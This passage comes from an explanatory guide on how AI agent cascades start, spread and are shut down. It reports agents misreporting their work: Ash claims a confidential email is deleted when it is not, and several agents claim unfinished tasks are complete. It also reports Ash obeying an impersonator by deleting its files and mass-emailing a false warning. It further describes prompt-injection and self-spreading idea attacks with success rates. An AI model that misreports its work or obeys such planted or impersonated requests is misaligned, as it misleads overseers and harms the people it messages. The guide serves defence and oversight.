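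Ten such attachments total only about 100 MB, while each agent's machine had 20 GB of storage. The mail server probably reached some smaller limit, which the published account doesn't identify. The attachments might have overloaded even a mailbox with no agent. Only the growing files depended on the agents, and they would have kept growing even if the researcher had sent only short messages. An owner therefore needs a size limit on incoming email and another on what an agent may store for each person.

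### Planted commands and plausible requests

An outsider can also try to make an agent repeat itself by planting a command in text that the agent reads. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this on an agent that managed email and another that analysed data files. They inserted into the user's instruction a command to repeat an action, aiming to keep each agent repeating itself until it reached its maximum number of rounds. The attack succeeded in 90 percent of attempts on the email agent and 85 percent on the data agent.

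But an outsider usually can't edit the user's instruction. When the same kind of command arrived in an email, it worked in 20 percent of attempts, and in a data file it never worked. An emailed command to take one specific wrong action worked in 60 percent of attempts. Commands of this second kind pose the greater risk of a cascade, because the action could be to email other agents.

An attack could be more effective if it passed through another agent. The data agent ignored commands in its files, but when Zhang and colleagues controlled that agent directly, its output made the email agent repeat itself in 80 percent of attempts. Asking the model to check for such attacks helped little. It detected none of the repeat commands when given them alone, and 20 percent when given the whole instruction.

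Those models are long out of date, and newer ones can be much better at spotting planted commands. Shapira and colleagues tested agents in 2026, and one of them decoded a disguised message, recognised that it would make other agents leak data and spread false information, and refused to post it. It also refused commands hidden in an image and fake system settings.

Plausible requests worked better. A researcher changed her display name to that of Ash's owner, described a made-up emergency and asked Ash to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list and others. According to the project's log, Ash contacted at least 52 agents. If each recipient had a 1 in 50 chance of sending the warning to 52 new agents, R would already be slightly above 1.

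An outsider can also keep influencing an agent after the first message. Another researcher persuaded Ash to write a set of rules with him and save a link to them in its memory. He could still edit the rules, so he added new instructions later. Ash refused about half of these at first but followed them all after he reworded them. Ash also shared the link with other agents without being asked.

These are individual cases, so they don't give a success rate to compare with the 2024 figures. But they suggest that an owner shouldn't rely on the model to recognise an attack, since a request to pass on an urgent warning may look like ordinary work.

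### Ideas that spread from agent to agent

In *Mind Viruses* (August 2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested whether an idea could keep spreading by persuading each agent that adopted it to pass it on. They used a language model to rewrite the starting messages repeatedly and kept the versions that spread best.

The first test used a team of six agents working on a shared software project. One agent had the idea from the start and could only send messages to the others. The researchers counted another agent as infected if, at the end of the test, its memory file clearly promoted the idea.

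A harmless idea about AI welfare spread among nearly all the models tested. A harmful one, that AI should dominate people, spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could reach only one teammate, ideas usually spread no further than that teammate.

The second test was a chain of meetings between two agents at a time. After each meeting, the software erased the conversation, so an idea could survive only in the agent's files. Infected agents then met new ones. Some ideas lasted for ten steps, although many became milder or turned into something else. Messages that asked for a specific action, such as creating an advertisement or deleting files, were more stable. All four tested survived 20 steps in a simplified version of the chain.

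An agent infected the next one in 55 percent of meetings when it had saved the message in a file that the software loaded into its instructions at the start of every session. When the message was in another file, the rate was 17 percent, mostly because the agent never brought it up. To cause more than one new infection on average, an infected agent has to meet only two new agents at the higher rate, but six at the lower one.

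Resistance also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the action messages even when they were in its own instructions, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do spread the messages less, often because they did the work and forgot to pass the messages on.

The easiest protection to add was a paragraph in the agent's instructions warning about self-spreading ideas. It stopped all the action messages. The researchers then tried more than 150 new messages against Claude Haiku 4.5 with this warning, and none got past the first recipient. But an agent with this warning may also refuse legitimate requests to pass something on.

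The warning may also miss subtler influence. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied how text that seems unrelated to an idea can bias a model towards it, and whether the bias passes between agents. Such a message contains no request to spread anything, so the agent has nothing obvious to refuse.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also compared messages the software pushed to the agents with messages the agents had to fetch using a tool. They plot the infection rate for fetched messages but don't list fetching among the factors that raised or lowered spread, so an owner shouldn't count on it as a defence. The agents were already running in both versions. Fetching does help when an agent isn't already running. If the agent collects its messages on a timer, it runs no more often when many strangers write, although a single run may then contain text from several of them.

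There is little sign of such spread outside the laboratory. In an archive of Moltbook posts up to March 2026, the researchers found about 2,000 attempts to start it, but no clear case of an idea continuing to spread from agent to agent. The most prominent attempt depended on seven bots that posted on a regular schedule, and it ended when they stopped. In the researchers' copy of the network, no message spread beyond the first agent it infected unless it got agents to install software that rewrote their instructions.

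They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Spreading was also easier in their chain than it would be in most businesses, because the agents usually had no other task and could edit their own instructions.

### Lists of allowed senders

The strictest defence is to start runs only for senders on an approved list. This suits an agent that works for one person or team, but a shop that accepts email only from existing customers would ignore questions from people who haven't ordered yet.

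The list has to identify people by something a stranger can't copy. When a researcher used the owner's display name in a channel where Ash already knew him, Ash noticed that his permanent Discord user ID didn't match the owner's. But in a new private channel, Ash accepted the name and deleted its own memory and settings files at his request. Ordinary software should check the user ID before the model reads the message. For email, it should also require the mail server to verify the sender's domain, because anyone can type a false address into the "From" line.

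A list of allowed senders doesn't help if one of them passes on a stranger's message. Ash's contacts received the false warning from Ash, whose address they had reason to trust.

### A separate allowance for strangers

The shop can accept email from anyone and still limit how much it spends on messages from strangers. For example, it could reserve $15 of its $20 daily ceiling for customers with an order and leave $5 for everyone else. Those customers could then still get answers during a flood of messages from strangers.

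This would hurt new customers. The $5 pays for 50 runs, which an attacker could use up with 13 emails if each led to four runs. A limit for each address would slow one sender, but an attacker can use many addresses, so the shop also needs the shared limit. Once the shop reaches that limit, the software should put strangers' emails in a folder for staff instead of discarding them.

### Fewer tools for runs that outsiders start

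An agent needs few tools to answer a customer. When an outsider starts a run, the shop could let the agent look up the sender's own order and reply to that sender, but not write to files, create scheduled jobs, install software or contact anyone else. Under these rules, Doug and Mira could not have created their growing files, and Ash could not have emailed its contacts.

This also makes the agent less helpful. It can't remember a customer's preferences, ask the courier about a missing parcel or arrange to check again tomorrow, so staff have to do those things. The shop can safely restore some of these abilities by replacing a general tool with a narrow one. For example, a tool that stores one delivery preference per customer can't fill the disk or change the agent's instructions.

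The restrictions also have to apply to any later runs that the first one sets off. If an outsider's email starts a run with few tools, and that run writes a note that starts an agent with many tools, the outsider's words have still reached the more powerful agent. The shop's software can mark the first run as started by an outsider and pass that mark along with the hop count, so every later run has the same restrictions until a person removes them.

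### Approval before a message goes further

A person can also approve messages before the software sends them. If the shop sends 70 replies on a busy day and each takes half a minute to check, that is 35 minutes of work. And a customer who writes at night has to wait until morning, which removes much of the reason for having the agent.

It is more practical to require approval only when a message would go to anyone other than the person who wrote in. Ordinary replies would go out immediately, while Ash's warning would have waited for approval from Ash's owner. The approver should see the original message as well as the draft, because an emergency warning looks more convincing without the stranger's request that prompted it.

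Requests for approval have to reach the real owner. When a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira to say that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account, they checked by messaging that account. The owner answered truthfully, but an impostor would have given the same answer. The software should send approval requests to a fixed place that neither outsiders nor the agent can change.

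### Messages the owner can see

At Every, anyone may message any colleague's agent in a channel or group conversation where its owner can see the exchange. The owner can also message it privately, but anyone else needs a sharing code to do so.

Willie Williams, the company's head of platform, said that letting only the owner message an agent would be much more secure, but colleagues then couldn't use one another's agents. Letting anyone message an agent privately would make it easy to extract information. The visibility rule was a compromise between the two, meant mainly to protect information rather than to prevent cascades.

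It could help with cascades too. The impersonation of Ash's owner failed in a shared channel and succeeded in a private one, where the owner was less likely to notice it. But the rule doesn't stop anything by itself, and an owner who is asleep won't see a loop begin. It also works best among colleagues, who know one another and can be held responsible for what they ask.

Even when people can see agents' conversations, the agents can also pass on harmful instructions in files. Williams said that letting agents share skills across a company could be "the biggest viral vector you could imagine". The people who can see a conversation also need to see what an agent has saved from it.

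A shop can't ask its customers to write in public, but it can keep a copy of every exchange for staff to read. Unlike the copies in the shared inbox, these have to go somewhere that doesn't trigger an agent.

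## Noticing a cascade and shutting it down

Each email in a cascade can look plausible on its own, so staff who read the shop's emails one at a time could watch for hours without noticing anything wrong. The software would report no errors either, because the triggers fire, the models write and the mail server accepts the messages. A dashboard that tracks the number of replies and response times would show the cascade as record weekend performance.

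Galletti (2026) similarly argues in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that a bank's agent can take an unexpected step towards its assigned goal and create problems that are hard to spot at the time and grow as it keeps working. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then base further actions on it. Someone who checks only the latest action may find it sensible.

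### Four signs to measure

To notice a cascade, the owner needs to measure how runs relate to one another. The table shows four such measurements for the loop in the shop's shared inbox.

| Sign | In the shop's loop | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with no human event in their lineage | None, since a customer's email started everything | Timers start runs without a person |
| Runs per original event | Up to 3,600 in a weekend | A complicated question |
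| The same agents starting each other repeatedly | Reply, checking, reply, checking | A few rounds of useful revision |
| Spending without finished tasks | Costs rise, but no more questions get settled | A long task that is still under way |

The first sign works best for loops that begin with a timer or another agent. The shop's owner can instead count the runs since a person last wrote. If a question normally takes one or two runs, ten in a row without another human message are worth checking.

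The highest number of runs per original event matters more than the average. If 39 emails lead to two runs each and one leads to 60, the average is only about 3.5.

Counting how often each agent appears in one lineage is better than looking for alternating pairs, which would miss the consultancy's three-agent loop. AWS's hop count for Lambda does this for functions. *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions* (Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande) gives the example `Lineage=43e12f0f:5`. The first part identifies the function, and the 5 means it has run five times for the same event.

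Ordinary software should decide whether a task is finished, for example by checking whether staff have closed the customer's case. Shapira and colleagues report several cases in which agents said they had completed a task when the system's state showed they had not.

An alarm also has to arrive in time. AWS can take hours to email the owner about a blocked loop, but it updates its count of blocked runs immediately, so the owner should set an alarm on that count. Spending figures should come from the run log if possible, because cloud bills lag about a day behind what agents spend, according to warnings Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. In one incident, an agent set up $6,531 of oversized computing infrastructure within 24 hours.

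### An accounting agent's $50,000 hour

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business, documents a case that shows how little time people may have to stop a malfunctioning agent. According to *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a global financial company was using an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The failure began without an attack, when the agent came across a corrupted empty value and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, and each attempt made more paid calls to other software. In under an hour, it made over 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

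This was one agent repeating itself, but a cascade between agents could spend money just as quickly if its runs used equally expensive tools. The accounting agent spent more than $830 a minute, about 600 times the estimated rate of the overnight loop on Claude Sonnet. To keep the loss below $1,000, someone would have had to notice the problem and stop the agent within about 70 seconds.

Churchill argues that the agent needed a limit that software checks before every paid call. At an average of about $3.33 a call, a limit of 200 calls would have stopped it after roughly $670. Churchill also says a spending alert would have come too late. That is true of an alert based on a delayed bill, but one based on the number of calls could have gone out within the first minute, though somebody would still have had to act on it almost immediately.

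The overnight loop produced no errors, but here a tool had failed, so a circuit breaker that counts errors might have worked if the tool kept failing. The agent could also write directly to the company's billing databases. Churchill suggests letting such an agent only propose corrections, which would have protected the live records but not prevented the wasted calls.

### The false alarm in Agents of Chaos

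Pressure to react quickly can lead people to shut down agents that aren't in a loop. The owner in *Agents of Chaos* shut down Flux, although a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. Shapira and colleagues later called the owner's response an overreaction.

A record of lineage would have helped the owner tell the difference. Suppose the agents write 12 messages, and a person prompts them before the first, fifth and ninth. If the owner only counts the messages, the exchange looks like one chain of 12 runs. The lineage record would show three chains of four runs, each started by a person.

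For each run, the log should record its identifier, the event that started it, the run that produced that event (if there was one), and the first event in the chain. It should also record whether a person caused that first event, what the run cost and how it ended. Software has to record this as the run happens, because nobody can reliably work it out later from the text of the messages. The log also needs to be somewhere the agents can't edit, since the agents in the experiment could change any file in their workspace.

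The owner might still have wanted to end the conversation, since it was using tokens for no clear purpose, but blocking one person's messages would have been enough. If the owner can't settle the question from the log, they should pause the agents and investigate, provided the pause is easy to reverse.

### Why writing "stop" can start more runs

An owner who writes "stop" in the channel to end a runaway conversation may set the agents off again, because that message is also an event and the triggers fire before any model has read it. HurumoAI's Slack triggers fired on jokes and instructions alike, so an order to stop could have started the agents too.

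In the five-agent channel, "everyone stop" starts five runs. If every agent acknowledges the order, and the others answer acknowledgements as often as any other message, the order leads to an average of 25 agent messages when R is 0.8. When R is 1.2, the new exchange has a 92 percent chance of never dying out.

An agent that obeys a stop command may still resume work on its next run if it didn't save the instruction. Agents that communicate by email may never see a stop command posted in a chat channel. The command works reliably only if ordinary software intercepts it and turns off the triggers before a model is involved.

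### Shutting down in order

The order of the shutdown matters, because anything left running can start more work while the owner is dealing with the rest.

1. Disable the triggers of every agent that might be involved, including timers and direct calls from other agents. Otherwise, new runs will start as fast as the owner stops the old ones. On AWS Lambda, the owner can first set the number of runs allowed at once to zero, which Puthran and colleagues describe as an "off switch", and then remove the trigger.
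2. Stop the active runs. Disabling a trigger doesn't necessarily affect a run that has already started, which could still send emails or create new jobs. The owner should record each run's last action, so that somebody can check for half-finished work.
3. Clear the waiting events by moving them to a place that doesn't trigger anything. If they stay in the queue, they can restart the loop when the triggers come back on. Deleting them would also delete customers' questions that arrived among the loop's messages.
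4. Withdraw the agents' credentials, such as passwords and access keys. This cuts off programs that can act without a trigger, including any that the owner doesn't know about.
5. Look for scheduled jobs and background scripts that the agents created, and remove them. Without credentials they can do less damage, but they can still fill a disk, and they may resume their work when the owner restores access.

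Withdrawing credentials earlier makes active runs fail partway through, and other software may respond by retrying them. If an agent uses its maker's login, withdrawing that login may also lock out the person handling the shutdown. But when an agent is spending $830 a minute, the owner should cut off its access first and deal with those problems afterwards.

The same applies if someone has stolen a key. Wiggers describes a three-person agency that received a $14,000 AWS bill in one day after attackers used its stolen access keys to run Claude. Disabling the agency's own triggers wouldn't have stopped them.

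An agent may also hold a credential that its owner can't withdraw. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. They gave it an access token for their own GitHub account, and it copied the company's private code there. The company could withdraw the assistant's access to the code, but it couldn't withdraw the testers' token. In such a case, the owner also needs to block the agent's outgoing connections.

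The search for leftovers should cover running programs, scheduled jobs, email forwarding rules and the agents' own instruction files. In Shapira and colleagues' setup, the agents could edit their instruction files, and the software loaded those files for every model turn. A line such as "keep checking for messages from Ash" would survive a shutdown. Comparing the files with copies from before deployment makes such changes easier to find. Churchill's company, Workloft, monitors long background jobs through the files they leave on disk, because jobs that have separated from the main program can run unnoticed.

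Operators need to check that the agents have stopped, because an agent's own report can be wrong. When a researcher asked the agent Ash to delete a confidential email, it wiped its local email setup and said the secret was gone. Ash's owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

As in the sandbox test, the owner should wait longer than the longest timer interval and confirm that no new runs, messages or charges have appeared before treating the shutdown as complete.

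### Restarting without replaying old events

Before restarting, the owner has to fix the cause. According to AWS, a common cause on Lambda is that a function's input and output settings point to the same place. In the shop, the owner could have the checking agent return its comments directly to the software instead of emailing them to the shared inbox.

A restarted trigger may treat everything that arrived during the pause as new. Polling can resume from its last check, and other services may resend notices that the shop never confirmed receiving. A rule to answer unread emails also applies to old ones. To avoid this, the triggers should at first accept only events that occur after the restart. A person or a script can then sort the older events by lineage, keeping the ones that came from people and setting aside any that agents produced.

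The software also needs its record of which events it has already handled. If the owner restores the whole system on Monday from Friday's backup, that record will date from Friday too, and emails the agent answered over the weekend will look unanswered.

The remaining events should go back in gradually. Suppose 40 customer emails are waiting after a day's pause. With the token bucket holding 10 runs and refilling at 6 an hour, 10 runs could start immediately and the other 30 over the next five hours. Staff can answer the urgent emails themselves. If a customer has written twice, the agent should receive both emails in one run, so that it doesn't answer a question the customer has already withdrawn.

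The agents' saved notes can also restart a loop. If the reply agent has saved a note to ask the checking agent for comments, it may do so at its next heartbeat. The owner should review these notes, then turn on one agent at a time with low limits. For the first hour, the software can save outgoing emails as drafts for staff to check.

### Repairing the effects on outsiders

*Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper from Dubai's financial regulator (DFSA), distinguishes trusted recovery from simply restoring a service. A firm also needs confidence in its "identities, systems, data and transaction records". For the shop, this means listing everything the agents sent or changed during the cascade and comparing the list with records from suppliers, banks and mail providers.

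Duplicate purchase orders are the most urgent to fix, because a supplier may ship the goods within hours. Staff can then correct wrong information given to customers, and finally apologise for repeated messages. They can often cancel an order or reverse a payment, but they can't undo an email that someone has read. If an agent has spread a false warning, as Ash did, staff should send a correction to every original recipient and ask them to forward it to anyone they warned.

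These corrections are safer if a person sends them. *Outnumbered* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes an agent at the software company ClickUp that treated confirming a webinar moderator as an emergency and alerted employees. The employee who had created it told it to apologise to everyone. That was reasonable with colleagues, but after a cascade, an agent's apologies could trigger the recipients' agents, whose replies could trigger the first agent again. Replies to a correction should therefore go to an inbox that doesn't trigger an agent.

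The permissions an owner gives agents beforehand largely determine how much needs repair after a cascade. ClickUp's agents can't delete anything or merge code into the live version of its product. A business with similar limits might have to remove hundreds of duplicate files, but it wouldn't have to recreate deleted ones.

### Rehearsing the procedure

Puthran and colleagues provide a sample program that creates a loop on purpose by writing each order back to the queue it came from. The tester sends one order and then checks that AWS has recorded a blocked run.

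The shop could rehearse in a sandbox, using its original, faulty triggers and a hard limit on the total number of runs. One employee starts the loop without telling the colleague on duty, who has to notice it, shut it down and restart the agents. The first employee also plants a harmless background script and a scheduled job, and leaves some old customer emails in the queue. To pass, the colleague has to find the script and the job, and restart the agents without letting them answer any old email twice.

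The most useful measurement is the time from the start of the loop until the last run ends. If that is 15 minutes, the shop would lose $1.50 at one run a minute and 10 cents a run. At the accounting agent's rate, 15 minutes would cost about $12,500. If the likely loss is too high, a stricter automatic limit will usually help more than asking staff to hurry.

At least one rehearsal should take place at night without the agents' owner, because the person on duty then may not have permission to disable a trigger or know where the switch is. Spencer Greenberg had to look for the switch during an incident, and he spent two days trying to stop calls to a restaurant.

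### Who is responsible

ClickUp has 1,300 employees and about 3,000 internal agents. Its "agent org chart" lists every agent by name, along with its owner. The owner is responsible for making sure the agent works as intended, and the agent messages them when it needs information. The dashboard also shows what each agent costs to run.

While showing Lazzaro the dashboard, the chief executive, Zeb Evans, found an agent that costs $9 per run. He wasn't immediately concerned, because it doesn't run often. But if it started 5.6 times a minute, like the agent in the overnight loop, it would cost about $3,000 an hour. A register should therefore list each agent's cost per run and the maximum number of runs per hour that the software allows.

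The register should also list what people need for a shutdown: each agent's triggers, what the agent can write to, which credentials it uses and how to turn it off. Every owner needs a deputy, in case the owner is on holiday or has left the company. Lazzaro doesn't report a cascade at ClickUp, so the article doesn't show how well the register would work during one.

Alarms need to reach a person directly. Evans no longer checks email or company chat threads, since an agent reads them and decides what he needs to know. An alarm sent there would reach the agent first, so urgent alarms should ring a phone that a person answers.

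Two agents in a loop can have different owners, each of whom sees an agent working as intended. A sensible rule is that anyone on duty may pause any agent, but the agents may restart only after one named person has checked the whole loop. That person also keeps the trigger graph up to date.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that users decide what their agents may do, and that the potential damage grows with the permissions they grant. An owner therefore remains responsible for stopping an agent even if a stranger's message started the cascade. A customer's agent won't appear in the shop's register, and the shop can't switch it off. But the shop can stop its own replies, block the agent's address from triggering a run, and phone the customer.
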